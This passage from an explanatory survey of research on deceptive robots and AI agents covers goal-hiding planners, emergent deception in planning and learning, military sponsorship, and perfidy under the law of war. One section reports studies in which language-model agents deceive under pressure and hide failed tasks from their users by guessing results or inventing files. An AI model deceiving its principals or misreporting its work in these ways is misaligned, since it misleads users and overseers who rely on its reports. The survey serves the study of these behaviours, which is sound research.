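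The method also extends to teams, whose members share their positions and goals and plan jointly. As in the planners of 2014 and 2017, however, Fang and colleagues still assume a passive observer who expects every robot to take the best path.

The 2026 experiments by Cao and colleagues, in which the observer learns from every trip, show how much that assumption matters when a robot repeats the same kind of journey. Each experiment lasted 400 trips on a grid with five possible goals, and the observer had to name the destination after seeing roughly the first half of a route. The Ambiguity Model, a learned planner from 2021 designed to keep several goals plausible, worked well at first because the observer had trained only on honest routes. Over six rounds with human viewers, ambiguity had stayed effective longer than exaggeration, but here the planner's route hardly varied, and the observer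 soon learned to recognise it.

Cao and colleagues' own planner, which learns to anticipate the observer's changes, kept producing new kinds of routes, though its trips were slightly longer. They also tested it against simulated pirates, which headed for whichever goal the observer rated most likely and tried to intercept the robot. As the observer gained experience, the pirates caught every type of robot more often, but the rate rose most slowly for the new planner.

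After each trip in these experiments, the robot received the observer's probabilities for all five goals and used them to improve its next route. This was a large advantage, because a hostile observer would probably not share them. A robot in the field would have to estimate them from its opponents' behavior, such as where the pirates went to wait.

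## Deception that arises from planning and learning, from 2018

Researchers built the goal-hiding planners to deceive, and gave each one a measure of how badly it misled its observer. From 2018, several groups described deception with the standard mathematics of planning under uncertainty, which can also show whether a robot would deceive if its designers rewarded only success at its task.

A robot's deception can have three sources:

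- **Scripted deception.** A rule tells the robot to deceive, as when the squirrel robot sees an orange ball and starts its false patrol.
- **Rewarded deception.** The robot's objective gives credit for false or uncertain beliefs, as in a planner that maximises the observer's probability for a decoy.
- **Emergent deception.** The objective covers only the task. The robot deceives because another agent's response affects its success and a false signal improves that response.

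The survey *AI Deception* (2025) similarly distinguishes systems whose objective explicitly includes influencing an observer's beliefs from systems that come to deceive without an explicit incentive. One way to tell them apart is to imagine an observer who can no longer affect the outcome. Scripted and rewarded deception would continue, whereas emergent deception would stop if the false signal had any drawback for the system. Wagner and Arkin's hider is a mixed case because its reason to deceive comes from the game's payoffs, but a rule then restricts it to false signals.

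### Markov decision processes and the guarded gate

A Markov decision process is a model of an agent that makes a series of choices with uncertain results. It has four parts: a set of states, a set of actions, the probability that each action in each state leads to each possible next state, and a reward for each action in each state. "Markov" means that these probabilities depend only on the current state and action, not on how the agent got there. A policy is a rule that gives an action for every state. A planner searches for the policy with the highest expected total reward.

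It can do this by working backwards. The value of a state *s* is the best total the agent can expect from there on:

*V*(*s*) = the highest value, over all actions *a*, of [reward for *a* in *s* + Σ *P*(*s*′ | *s*, *a*) × *V*(*s*′)].

The sum runs over every possible next state *s*′. The planner can calculate the values of earlier states from those of later ones.

Suppose a robot earns 10 points for getting through a guarded gate. It loses 1 point if it drives straight there, which succeeds 20% of the time. It loses 3 points in all if it first feints towards another entrance. If the guard believes the feint and moves away, the robot gets through 90% of the time. If not, its chance is still 20%. Let *q* be the probability that the guard believes the feint.

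After the feint, the robot is in one of two states. With the guard fooled, the value is 0.9 × 10 = 9, and with the guard still in place it is 0.2 × 10 = 2. Working back to the start gives

direct route = 0.2 × 10 − 1 = 1

feint = 9*q* + 2(1 − *q*) − 3 = 7*q* − 1.

The feint is better when 7*q* − 1 is greater than 1, so when *q* is above 2/7, or about 29%. The planner then sends a false signal, although its reward depends only on reaching the gate and the penalties for getting there.

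### A rule for choosing among scripted tricks

Even when a robot uses a Markov model, its designers may supply the deceptive movements. In *Using Markov Decision Process to Model Deception*, Ayub, Morales and Banerjee (2019) wanted a simulated mobile robot to keep fooling the same person over many rounds. They gave it the exaggerating, switching and ambiguous movements of Dragan and colleagues, along with an honest direct route. Each deceptive movement also had a second version, in which the robot doubled back to the other target at the last moment.

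The program starts with equal probabilities for the four strategies. After using one, it halves that strategy's probability and shares the difference among those it has used less. This makes repetition less likely without creating a fixed sequence that people could learn. The printed formula would raise a probability of 0.25 to 0.375, but the explanation implies halving. Despite the title, the robot has no reward to maximise and does not predict what the viewer believes, so its deception is scripted.

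Sixty people watched 20 rounds each. Half saw the adaptive method, and half saw strategies chosen at random. They moved a slider between the two targets to show where they thought the robot was going. The error was the slider's average distance from the real target, on a scale from 0 to 1. In the adaptive group, the average error stayed between 0.47 and 0.57 in all 20 rounds. Leaving the slider in the middle would give an error of 0.5, so experience gave these viewers almost no advantage. In the random group, the error fell after the first few rounds.

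Ayub and colleagues report that the two groups' error scores differed significantly from the fifth round on, although the tests in their table compare one group with a fixed reference value, not with the other group. The honest route may have helped mislead viewers, since those who had learned to distrust a robot heading straight for a target could be wrong when it really was going there.

### Objectives that reward misleading an observer

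A planner with an explicit objective can compute a deceptive route. *Deceptive Decision-Making Under Uncertainty* (Savas, Verginis and Topcu, 2021) extended goal-hiding route planning to settings where a robot's actions have uncertain outcomes, such as a city with unpredictable traffic.

Their observer model adds a number, α, for how inefficient the observer expects the robot to be. Roughly, the model divides the robot's progress towards each goal by α before turning progress into probabilities. Halfway along the direct route in the earlier open-floor example, the robot had made 5 metres of progress towards its real goal and 3 towards the decoy. The observer gives the real goal a probability of 88% if α is 1, but only 55% if α is 10. An observer that expects the robot to wander learns little from its movement, so a detour cannot mislead the observer much. In one test grid, the planner stopped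 deceiving and took the shortest route once α reached 20.

To make the robot exaggerate, Savas and colleagues charge it at every step before it reaches a goal:

cost = 1 + (probability of the real goal) − (probability of the likeliest decoy).

Each step has a cost of 0 when the observer is certain of the decoy, 1 when the two goals are tied, and 2 when the observer is certain of the real goal. Ten steps with the real goal at 23% and a single decoy at 77% would have a total cost of 4.6, while five steps with the real goal at 88% would total 8.8, so the longer, more misleading route has the lower cost. For ambiguous behaviour, the cost is the sum of the differences between all the goals' probabilities.

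The planner minimises the expected total cost by linear programming, which finds the best solution to a problem whose objective and constraints are all linear. The unknowns are the expected number of times the robot takes each action in each state. The constraints require arrivals at each state to match departures, and the robot to reach its real goal with the highest possible probability. A second calculation picks the quickest of the equally good solutions. Linear programming finds the best policy overall for the given cost, whereas gradually bending a path, as Dragan and colleagues did, can stop at a route that no small change improves, even if a very different route would be better.

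Two online studies tested the routes on people. In the first, 320 people each saw part of a route through a grid with obstacles and two possible goals. The new planner induced wrong guesses about ten times as often as the shortest route and twice as often as path-bending. Simply visiting the decoy first also worked well.

The second study had 240 participants and four possible goals. The route that visited the decoy nearest the real goal was the same as the shortest route. The new planner did significantly better than that route, but not significantly better than path-bending on people's first guesses. It did better than path-bending when people also named a second most likely goal, because fewer of them included the real goal.

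Each study used a single map, and everyone who judged a given method saw parts of the same route. The results may therefore reflect those routes as much as the methods. The comparison also left out the strongest of Masters and Sardina's four strategies, which avoids every location that would reveal the real goal.

A simulation on Manhattan's road network, using real traffic speeds, showed how a deadline limits deception. When the robot had to arrive within 30 minutes with 80% probability, it took the shortest route. When it had 40 minutes, it crossed to the other side of the network and approached the decoy first.

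This is rewarded deception, since the objective counts the observer's mistakes. The robot would make the same detour even if the observer could do nothing.

### What deceptive reinforcement learning learns

In reinforcement learning, an agent learns from the rewards that follow its actions instead of starting with a complete model of its world. Many methods learn Q-values, which estimate the total future reward for taking a given action in a given state and then following the agent's policy. *Deceptive Reinforcement Learning for Privacy-Preserving Planning* (Liu, Yang and colleagues, 2021) used Q-values to hide an agent's destination.

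Their agent first learns a separate set of Q-values for each possible destination, as though each were the real one. When it acts, it estimates how probable each destination looks to an observer. Among the actions that make progress towards the real destination, it picks the one that leaves these probabilities most even, as measured by Shannon entropy. For example, it would choose an action that leaves two destinations at 50% each (an entropy of 1 bit) over one that leaves them at 88% and 12% (0.53 bits). It drops a false destination from the calculation once pretending to go there is no longer plausible.

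A second method adds irrationality, so the agent weighs the Q-value of each action against how little sense its whole route would make for any destination. An observer who assumes the agent travels sensibly then has trouble explaining the route.

During training, the agent in both methods learns only how to reach each destination efficiently. Liu and colleagues added the deception afterwards, in the rule for choosing actions. This makes it closer to rewarded deception than to deception that the agent discovered.

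They tested the methods on path-planning maps and in the game *Pacman*. One measure was the probability of the most likely false destination minus that of the real one, averaged over a route. A positive score means that a false destination looked more likely on average. Honest routes scored −0.24, ambiguous routes −0.16, and irrational routes −0.13 or −0.009, depending on the weight given to irrationality. The improvements were statistically significant, but every average was negative, so the methods made the real destination harder to identify without usually making a false one look more likely. The more irrational agent sometimes travelled over four times as far as an honest one.

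Liu and colleagues also showed routes to 69 people and, unlike most earlier experimenters, warned them that the agent might be hiding its destination. After a quarter of the route, people were guessing almost at random even when the agent was honest, perhaps because they expected a trick. Deception helped more with five possible destinations than with three. When there were three, people who had seen three-quarters of the route identified the destination of ambiguous agents slightly more often than that of honest ones. The participants had little at stake, and the researchers did not test whether people with more to lose would look harder.

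In *Deceptive Reinforcement Learning in Model-Free Domains*, Lewis and Miller (2023) found that the ambiguity method, which adds deception after training, was ineffective when the agent had to learn from experience alone. An agent that practises efficient routes learns little about the indirect ones it will need for deception. Their replacement behaves deceptively during training, so it explores the relevant parts of the map. It performed about as well as the original method did with a complete model, and it also handles continuous movements.

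### Rewards that depend on an observer's belief

Rewarded and emergent deception are harder to distinguish in an earlier, more general model. In *Deception in Optimal Control*, Ornik and Topcu (2018) started with an agent that has an ordinary reward and an adversary that can reduce that reward by working out what the agent wants. They replaced the reward *R*(*s*, *a*) with a belief-induced reward, *L*(*s*, *B*, *a*), which also depends on the adversary's current belief *B*.

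The planner then treats the adversary's belief as part of the state. If the agent can be in 25 places and the adversary can hold 25 beliefs, the enlarged problem has 625 states. The agent's actions change both its location and the adversary's belief. If the next belief depends only on the present belief, location and action, the enlarged problem is a Markov decision process, and standard methods can find the best policy.

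In the main example, robbers want to reach one of three banks on a grid, and the police do not know which. At the real target, the robbers gain 10 points per step if the police suspect another bank and lose 10 if the police suspect the right one. The robbers score nothing anywhere else. At each step, the police keep their current belief with 90% probability. Otherwise they switch to a bank that the robbers have just moved closer to or reached, if there is one.

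The direct policy is to go to the target and stay there, but the police eventually identify the bank and the long-run average approaches −10 per step. The best policy is to leave the bank once the police have identified it, head for another until they change their minds, and then return.

A rough calculation shows why this is worthwhile. While the robbers stay at the target, the police have a 10% chance of identifying it at each step, so the robbers collect 10 points per step for about ten steps and then lose 10 points once. Misleading the police again takes about ten more steps. The robbers therefore gain 90 points in roughly 21 steps, or 4.3 per step, not counting any extra travel. The simulated average was about 3.9.

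Ornik and Topcu also tested the planner with less information. When it knew only that the chance of the police changing their minds lay between 5% and 20%, the average fell to about 3.5. The average fell further when the planner could not observe the police's beliefs, but the approximate policy for that case still did much better than going straight to the bank. Barring the robbers from both false targets greatly reduced their earnings, while barring them from only one made almost no difference because they could use the other.

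A second example used camouflage. The agent gets the most reward by staying at a target, but gets nothing if the adversary thinks the agent is within one square of its true position. Camouflage deducts 5 points per step and hides each movement 90% of the time. Once the adversary finds the agent, the best policy is to walk away in full view and then return under camouflage. The adversary still thinks the agent is where it last appeared, so the agent has created a false belief by letting accurate information go out of date.

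Ornik and Topcu acknowledge that the adversaries in both examples were easy to fool because they had no memory of earlier tricks and repeatedly fell for the same one. Their definition of deception is also very broad, covering any use of knowledge about the adversary's beliefs, or about how those beliefs affect the reward, to choose a better policy. It would include a robot signalling its true goal so that a helpful observer would open a door.

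The robbers' reward depends on the police's belief, so this is formally rewarded deception. But the belief represents where the police would set a trap. A designer could instead model a trap that appears wherever the police expect the robbers, with a reward of 10 for robbing a bank or −10 for being caught. The best policy would be the same, even though the reward would no longer include belief. If the police could not set traps, the robbers would go straight to the bank and stay there. By that standard, their behaviour is much closer to emergent deception than the detours of Savas and colleagues' robot are.

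### Deception from task rewards alone

*Multi-Agent Actor-Critic for Mixed Cooperative-Competitive Environments* (2017) includes a simulated test environment called *physical deception*. A team of agents knows which of several landmarks is the target, and an adversary has to work it out from their movements. According to *Coding for Distributed Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2021), the team's reward rises as its nearest member gets closer to the target and falls as the adversary gets closer. No part of the reward measures what the adversary believes.

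Suppose two agents face two landmarks 10 metres apart, one of which is the target. If both agents go to the target, the adversary can follow them. If they take one landmark each, the adversary cannot tell which is the target, so it chooses wrongly half the time and ends up 5 metres from the target on average. The team loses nothing by splitting up, because only one member has to reach the target. *Shaping Advice in Deep Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2021) accordingly states that the agents have to learn to split up and cover the landmarks.

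This is emergent in that there was no explicit reward for deception, but the designers chose a situation in which deception was the obvious solution and named it accordingly. Covering both landmarks also hides the target without making the wrong one look more likely. A clearer example of false signalling comes from AlphaStar, which DeepMind trained to play the strategy game *StarCraft II*. The survey *AI Deception* (2023) describes how AlphaStar pretended to send its troops one way while planning an attack elsewhere, which was possible because players see only part of the map.

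Robots can also conceal information from people whose goals they share. Sagheb, Gandhi and Losey (2023), in *Should Collaborative Robots be Transparent?*, considered a person and a robot arm building a tower together. Both get the same reward, but the person does not know whether the robot can reach all the blocks or only the small, nearby ones. A capable robot could reveal its ability by picking up a large block. Sagheb and colleagues proved that in some situations the best policy is for either kind of robot to build the smaller tower, so the person does not learn which kind it is.

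Concealing the robot's ability can help both partners, as an invented example shows. Suppose that if the robot shows its ability, the team loses 2 points in the first round, because the person has not yet adapted, and gains 1 point in every later round. The team needs at least four rounds to come out ahead. If the person takes two rounds to adapt, losing the team 2 points in each, it needs at least seven. This fits the general finding that concealment is more likely to be best when the interaction is short or the person learns slowly. In user studies with 43 people in total, participants earned more during short interactions with robots that withheld information, and rated them about as highly as transparent robots.

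Sagheb and colleagues say this behaviour "emerges naturally" from the robot's best policy, even when there is no conflict. Wagner and Arkin's test would correctly return "false", because the robot has no use for a false signal. The person remains uncertain but does not come to believe anything untrue. Sagheb and colleagues contrast this with earlier work on competing drivers, in which an autonomous car makes misleading movements at a junction so that a human driver will let it go first.

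### Which assumptions make the feint pay

The gate example proves that a reward for success can be enough to produce a false signal. Its costs and probabilities were chosen to make that point, so it does not show how often real tasks have this structure. Changing these values one at a time shows which ones the result depends on.

| Change to the example | Best honest option | Feint | The feint wins if *q* is above |
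|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 7*q* − 1 | 29% |
| The guard's belief has no effect on success | 1 | −1 | never |
| The feint costs 6 points | 1 | 7*q* − 4 | 71% |
| A guard who sees through the feint always stops the robot | 1 | 9*q* − 3 | 44% |
| The robot can wait for a change of guard, at a cost of 2 and with a 60% chance of success | 4 | 7*q* − 1 | 71% |
| The gate is worth 100 points | 19 | 70*q* + 17 | 3% |
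| The designer subtracts 6 points for any feint | 1 | 7*q* − 7 | never |

The second row corresponds to Wagner and Arkin's dependence condition. Unlike their test, this calculation accounts for the size of the stakes. When the gate is worth 100 points, a feint with a 1-in-20 chance of success is worth trying. The table also shows that designers can discourage deception by penalising it, if they can recognise it, or by providing a better honest option.

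The most questionable assumption is that *q* stays fixed. The model represents the guard only as a set of probabilities, so the guard cannot learn that the robot feints or reason about why. A guard who knew the planner's rule would stop believing the robot's feints, *q* would fall, and the direct route would become the better choice. By contrast, the pursuer in the example chase from *A Dynamic Game Framework for Rational and Persistent Robot Deception* knows that deception is possible and updates its beliefs as it watches. Deception can still affect the outcome because the pursuer has to act before it is certain.

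The planner also needs a value for *q*, which a designer might supply, as in the examples above, or the robot might estimate from experience. A robot that learns by trial and error does not need *q*. Its overall chance of success after a feint is 0.2 + 0.7*q*, and the feint is worthwhile whenever this exceeds 40%. The robot can learn whether it does by counting how often it gets through the gate after feinting, without recording anything about what the guard believes.

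### Whether the planner intends to deceive

By the causal-games definition, which tests intention through behaviour, the gate planner deceives intentionally although nobody told it to deceive. If the guard were certain to leave, the direct route would succeed 90% of the time and be worth 8 points, while the feint would be worth 6. The planner would then choose the direct route, so it feints in order to move the guard. The guard falsely believes that the robot is heading for the other entrance, and the robot's own plan shows that it does not share that belief.

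Other papers set stricter requirements for deception. *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026) argues that an agent can intentionally cause false beliefs only if it understands that others can hold them. Similarly, *Learning to Deceive in Multi-Agent Hidden Role Games* (2022), which studies games where players hide which side they are on, holds that a deceiver must model how others will interpret its actions.

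The gate planner probably does not meet this standard. Its model contains a number that the designer labelled "the probability that the guard believes the feint". If the designer renamed it "the probability that the guard walks away", every calculation would stay the same. The calculations alone therefore cannot establish that the robot represents a belief rather than a useful pattern in the guard's movements.

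Behaviour in new situations would be better evidence. Suppose the robot has learned to feint in front of a guard who is always watching, and one day the guard has his back turned. A robot that models what the guard can see should skip the pointless feint and drive straight to the gate. One that has learned only that feints tend to precede success would probably feint anyway. That second robot would still count as a deceiver under Bond and Robinson's definition, as the Lausanne robots might.

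Whether a robot models others' beliefs or has only learned a habit matters more for predicting what it will do in unfamiliar settings than for predicting whether it will deceive in familiar ones. If an old trick stopped working, a robot that models beliefs could invent a new one, but a robot that has learned a habit would need more training.

### Experiments on physical robots and simulated bodies, 2025–2026

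Evidence from physical robots is still limited. In *Online Learning of Deceptive Policies under Intermittent Observation*, Puthumanaillam, Padmanabhan and colleagues (2025) tested learned deception on an autonomous boat and a drone, but they made deceiving an observer part of the problem, so the deception did not emerge from an ordinary task.

Boxing is a more natural setting for emergent deception, because a feint can create an opening. In *RoboStriker*, Yin, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained humanoid robots to box. The robots first learned movements from about half an hour of recordings of professional boxers, counting mirrored copies. They then practised in simulation, first against a stationary opponent and later against one another in a zero-sum game. The team also ran the learned policies on real Unitree G1 robots. The main measures of tactical performance, win rates and striking efficiency,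 do not measure whether one robot misled another. Researchers would need to check whether an opponent defended against a punch that never came, and whether the attacker stopped making the movement when it no longer drew that response. Even a movement that met both conditions might have been copied from a human boxer.

Language models have had more chances to deceive, mostly without physical bodies. *Lies We Can See* (Ahn, Kim and colleagues, 2026) gave vision-language models, which process images as well as text, control of characters in a three-dimensional version of the game *Among Us*. Two imposters try to kill six crewmates without being caught, while the crewmates complete tasks and hold meetings to vote out suspects. The imposters win if they reduce the crew to their own number or survive until time runs out. These conditions do not mention false beliefs, but the game is built around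 a secret role, so the deception emerges in a setting designed to reward it.

The models deceived through both speech and movement. They invented alibis, pretended to work on tasks, waited for witnesses to leave before killing, and fled afterwards. In 192 matches, some imposters received tactical advice with worked examples, while others received only the rules and their role. The difference in win rates was not statistically significant, so the models did not depend on being given tactics. However, their training data may well have covered the game, so strategies that look newly discovered could have come from that data.

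Whether the deception caused the wins is less clear. In the same 192 matches, killing out of sight and fleeing were most strongly linked to winning, but both are partly signs of a successful kill. Pretending to do tasks was almost unrelated to winning in those matches, but in a separate comparison of six models, the three most successful pretended 6.6 times as often as the three least successful. Six models are too few to settle the question. Of the crew's 105 wins in the first set, 98 came from finishing the tasks and only seven from voting out both imposters. This could mean that the imposters lied well or that the crewmates were bad at spotting lies.

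Ahn and colleagues caution that some of what they labelled deception may simply be competent play. The imposters made no kills in ten games when they had only a first-person view, so the remaining experiments gave the models a map of every player's last known position, which a robot would not have.

### Results from text-only agents

Experiments on software agents are larger and show more directly how incentives affect deception. *DecepEval* (2026) tested nine language models on 1,532 problems set in professional scenarios. Each problem had a neutral version and one that added pressure, an incentive, an opportunity or a conflict. These additions increased deception across the models, including those that rarely deceived in the neutral versions. This is broadly what the gate calculation would predict, since changing the situation can make a false signal advantageous even when the agent's instructions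 stay the same.

Agents can also deceive the people they work for. In *Are Your Agents Upward Deceivers?*, Guo, Liu and colleagues (2025) gave 11 models tasks that they could not complete as asked, for example because a tool was broken. The agents typically concealed the failure by guessing a result, substituting another source or making up a file. In *Evolving Deception* (2026), agents that repeatedly competed for rewards and revised their own strategies gradually turned to deception, even where honest strategies could succeed.

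These studies often have to infer the goal that a deception serves. *When Do Large Language Models Exhibit Unsolicited Deception?* (2025) avoids the question of inner intent by defining deception by two conditions. The output must contradict what the system has been given or trained on, and it must be something that would help the system follow its instructions if a trusting reader believed it. Like Bond and Robinson's definition, this one depends on falsehood and benefit. It suits written answers better than movements, because a robot that drives left makes no statement that an experimenter can check.

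A text-only agent also avoids most of the difficulties of deceiving with a body. *Understanding Large Language Models* describes a scenario in which a burglar asks where an expensive item is, and GPT-4 consistently suggests pointing to the wrong room. A robot in that house would have to notice the burglar, work out whether he could see its arm, point clearly, and avoid giving the answer away by where it looked or stood. In Wagner and Arkin's physical experiment, the hider's driving caused every failure.

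## Why military sponsors paid for the research

The US Office of Naval Research (ONR) funded the research on Wagner and Arkin's hiding robot, the squirrel robot and the simulated mobbing birds. The Army, the Air Force, the Navy and the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA) later supported research on planners that hide a robot's goal. But the grant announcements are mostly about getting robots to work in teams, and nearly all the published military reasons for robot deception come from the researchers and their universities.

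### The Navy's programme on robot teams

In 2009, Wagner and Arkin credited an ONR project called Heterogeneous Unmanned Networked Teams, or HUNT. The grant number they printed, BS123456, looks like a placeholder left over from a template. In 2011, they gave the number as N00014-08-1-0696 and identified the grant as part of the Multidisciplinary University Research Initiative, a Defense Department programme. The "08" fits 2008, the year HUNT began.

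Penn Almanac's *$7.5 Million Grant for Penn Engineering to Develop Cooperation Principles* announced a five-year ONR award under the same programme to eight universities, including Georgia Tech. The article doesn't use the name HUNT, but the sponsor, length and main universities match, so this is almost certainly the same project. The researchers were to study ant colonies, dolphins that fish together and human political coalitions to find principles of cooperation for teams of unmanned vehicles, but the announcement does not mention deception.

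Stephen Pratt, a biologist on the project, came closest to explaining what ONR wanted. In Arizona State University's *Engineers seek out bio-inspired solutions*, he said one of ONR's long-term challenges was managing large numbers of fairly sophisticated vehicles in the air, on land and underwater. Animal groups were attractive models because they can keep working without central control. Arizona Board of Regents' *HUNT*, a grant record, lists Pratt's share as $300,934, or about 4% of the $7.5 million. None of these records gives a figure for the deception work.

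Deception was one of several animal behaviours the project studied. According to Georgia Tech Alumni Magazine's *Arkin Studies Animals to Build Smarter Robots* (2014), Arkin's group began with birds whose males gather around an especially attractive rival to meet females. The group used this as a model for spreading vehicles out behind enemy lines without a strict formation. It then studied wolf packs, then mobbing birds, and later robot deception more broadly. Arkin regarded all of these as biologically inspired group behaviour, which helps explain why a grant for research on cooperation also paid for research on deception.

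The Army may also have helped fund the research. *Ronald C. Arkin* (University of Notre Dame, 2013), a talk abstract, describes the group's work on animal models, including deception, as research for both the Army and the Navy. The 2009 and 2011 acknowledgements name only the Navy but describe its support as partial.

The group's later work on shills and robot teams had a civilian sponsor, the National Science Foundation, which Arkin, Pettinati and colleagues (2021) credited in *Misdirection in Robot Teams*. The project's subtitle nevertheless included the phrase "operational advantage".

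### Army and DARPA support for planning research

In 2018, Ornik and Topcu acknowledged grants from DARPA, the Air Force Research Laboratory and the Army Research Office. Their paper presents the work as a general mathematical theory of deception, with warfare as one of several settings. It simulates robbers who mislead the police about which bank they will rob.

The Army also supplied some of the researchers. Brian Sadler of the Army Research Laboratory co-wrote *Deceptive Planning for Resource Allocation* (Chen, Savas and colleagues, 2022), which extended goal-hiding to large teams. Its planner hides how a team will divide itself among several places. For example, a swarm of 100 drones might need to send 70 to a northern bridge and 30 to a southern one, while the enemy knows only that the split will be 70–30 or 30–70. The swarm can start out as though most of it were heading south, as long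 as the right numbers end up at each bridge. In a study with 320 people, the planned movements misled observers, who also tended to favour goals near the starting point.

Rostobaya and colleagues' 2025 paper, in which an attacker hides its destination from a defender, acknowledges support from one of the Army Research Laboratory's research alliances, and one co-author worked at the laboratory. According to Georgia Tech's *Army Grant Supports Development of Intelligent, Adaptive and Resilient Robot Teams* (2017), the alliance started with a five-year, $27 million grant. Its stated purpose was to develop robot teams that could help people on dangerous missions, such as rescuing hostages, in contested environments. As with HUNT, deception was one topic within a much larger programme on teams.

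The Navy was still funding this research in 2026, when Fang and colleagues credited an Office of Naval Research grant for their planner, which chooses a robot's route a few steps at a time. Sadler, by then at the University of Texas at Austin, was again a co-author.

The U.S. Army statement *Army researchers showcase the role of deception at conference* openly promotes deception research for defending computer networks. It describes several papers, including one, involving a DARPA programme, on where to place decoys. This shows that the Army values the theory of deception, but it is not evidence that the Army asked for deceptive robots.

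A military grant does not make a researcher's proposal military policy. Rostobaya and colleagues state that their views do not reflect those of the Army, the Defense Department or the US government. Georgia Tech states in its 2010 press release, *Researchers give robots the capability for deceptive behavior*, that the principal investigator, not the Office of Naval Research, is responsible for the content.

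### What the researchers thought armies might do with it

The researchers were much more specific than their sponsors about military uses. The main example in Wagner and Arkin's 2011 article is a robot hiding from soldiers who are overrunning its base. In Georgia Tech's *Squirrels and Birds Inspire Researchers to Create Deceptive Robots* (2012), Arkin proposed uses for both strategies taken from animals. The table compares these and later proposals with the tests the researchers had run.

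| Proposed use | Who proposed it | Tests of the method |
|---|---|---|
| Hiding a valuable robot when a base falls | Wagner and Arkin | Simulation and two small wheeled robots |
| Guarding ammunition or supplies until help arrives | Arkin, in the Georgia Tech release | Simulation and two laboratory robots |
| Feigning strength when a robot cannot defend itself | Arkin, in the Georgia Tech release | Simulation |
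| Hiding which places a robot team will occupy | Chen and colleagues | Calculated movements shown to people |
| Drawing an enemy's defences to the wrong place | Rostobaya and colleagues | Simulation |

The evidence falls well short of showing that deceptive robots could guard military supplies. Arkin suggested that a false patrol could delay theft until reinforcements arrived. In the trials with physical robots, the thief always succeeded if it had five minutes or more. A real depot would be much larger and the times would differ, but the tactic would still help only if reinforcements arrived during the extra time it gained.

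A robot that is outmatched or unable to fight could feign strength. Georgia Tech Alumni Magazine gave the examples of a robot low on power or out of ammunition. The mobbing simulations give this idea some support, but they also showed that a bluff can increase the danger if the group is too small to scare off its enemy.

A robot may also need to avoid being fooled. Wagner and Arkin considered strategies for resisting deception especially important for the military, although their experiments focused on the deceiver. Arkin and colleagues later made countering misdirection an explicit goal of their project on robot teams. Research on the subject continues. UC Santa Barbara's *Learning Vulnerabilities using Deception, Targeted Search, and Innovative Experimentation* describes a project with the Naval Postgraduate School that aims to predict and manipulate an adversary's AI systems. The researchers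 have also designed policies to defend against attackers who secretly feed false data to sensors.

### Basic research and fielded systems

None of the papers, grant records or announcements describes a military using one of these models in the field. Armed forces might keep such a system secret, so this is weak evidence that none exists. But it means there is no public record of how any of the models performs against a real enemy.

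The published work is basic research. The 2014 alumni magazine described Arkin as working with computer models and "little bots in the lab". Arkin saw it as a strength that such research was not tied to one kind of vehicle. Pratt had expected any engineering product to come towards the end of HUNT.

The planning research was at a similar stage more than a decade later. Fang and colleagues tested their method only in simulation. In one of their examples, a volleyball attack, three players run towards one side of the net to draw the blockers while a fourth keeps a path open on the other side. The planner penalizes any split other than three and one, but doesn't fix which player takes which role. An army could use the same mathematics to disguise where its robots will attack, but it would first need robots that can carry out the plan on rough ground and some way of estimating what the enemy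 believes.

### Ruses, perfidy and the payoff calculation

The law of war permits a great deal of deception. Article 37 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions, allows ruses but prohibits killing, injuring or capturing an enemy by perfidy. Perfidy means inviting an enemy to believe that the law entitles him to protection, or obliges him to give it, intending to betray that trust. Examples include pretending to surrender, to be wounded or to be a civilian. A ruse misleads the enemy without inviting this kind of trust or breaking any other rule of the law of war. The article's examples of ruses are camouflage, decoys, mock operations and misinformation.

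The United States signed the protocol but never ratified it. However, it is a party to the Hague Convention of 1907, whose regulations forbid killing or wounding enemies treacherously.

Most of the battlefield tricks that the Georgia Tech researchers proposed look like ordinary ruses. A false trail, a patrol of empty stores and a show of strength all mislead the enemy about military facts, and none relies on the enemy's respect for the law.

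A payoff calculation doesn't distinguish a lawful ruse from perfidy, as a hypothetical ambush shows. An armed robot waits in the left of two lanes, and an enemy patrol has to choose one. The robot gets 1 if the patrol takes the left lane and −1 if it takes the right, and the patrol's payoffs are the opposite. The robot can send one of two signals. It can put a dummy robot in the right lane so that the left looks safer, or it can display a red cross so that the patrol mistakes the robot for a medical vehicle. In either case, it opens fire if the patrol comes close.

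| Signal | Patrol goes left | Robot's average payoff | Under Article 37 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dummy robot in the right lane | 80% | 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6 | Permitted ruse |
| Red cross on the armed robot | 90% | 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8 | Perfidy, if the attack kills or injures anyone |

This is the two-corridor game with the payoffs swapped, so dependence is 1 and correspondence is −1. Wagner and Arkin's test returns "true" whichever signal the robot is considering. A robot that then picks the signal with the higher average payoff will display the red cross.

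The other models also leave out the reason the patrol trusts the red cross, which is what makes the act perfidious. A goal-hiding planner measures how probable each destination looks to an observer, and a Markov decision process uses the chance that each action succeeds. Both calculations could show that the patrol is likely to trust the red cross. They may even favour the unlawful signal, because soldiers who respect the law have good reason to trust it. If such tricks made soldiers suspicious of real ambulances, wounded people would suffer, but the matrix for a single encounter doesn't include that.

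A designer could remove the red cross from the robot's list of signals or attach a very large penalty to using it. This would work for signs the designer had anticipated, but in other cases whether a signal is lawful depends on the context. A white flag, for example, is lawful if the surrender is genuine. A soldier who pretends to be wounded to kill an enemy commits perfidy, but a robot that pretends to have broken down probably does not, because the law does not protect a disabled machine as it protects a wounded person.

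Whether Article 37 applies also depends on what the robot does next. An unarmed supply robot that displayed a red cross only to avoid being destroyed would not kill, injure or capture anyone, so Article 37 would not apply. The display would still be unlawful because Article 38 prohibits improper use of the emblem. To apply these rules, the robot would need information about its planned actions and the legal meaning of its signals, or a person would have to make the judgement.

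### The press reaction and the researchers' replies

Georgia Tech encouraged dramatic coverage. Its 2010 press release opened with a robot deceiving an enemy soldier and compared the scene to a *Terminator* film, although in the experiment one small robot fooled another. In *Military Research Teaches Robots How to Deceive Each Other* (2010), Popular Science warned readers that their robots "may soon be lying to you". In *Fooled You! Robots Learn How to Deceive* (2010), Georgia Tech summarised a Discovery News story that presented deception as a possible tool for battlefield robots. *Time* and *New York Magazine* also covered the research that autumn.

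The squirrel robot drew a second round of attention in 2012. Fox News wrote that future robots might use "devious behavior" against human enemies. It also repeated the claim that the robot had lured its opponent to a false location, which the published results do not establish. Machine Design's *Developing Deception in Robots and Intelligent Machines* (2013) called machines that can deceive people "a somewhat frightening idea".

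The researchers raised ethical concerns before most of this coverage appeared. In the 2010 release, Arkin said they had worried about the ethics from the beginning and strongly encouraged discussion of what rules, if any, should limit such robots. Wagner predicted that most social robots would rarely use deception but still considered it an important tool.

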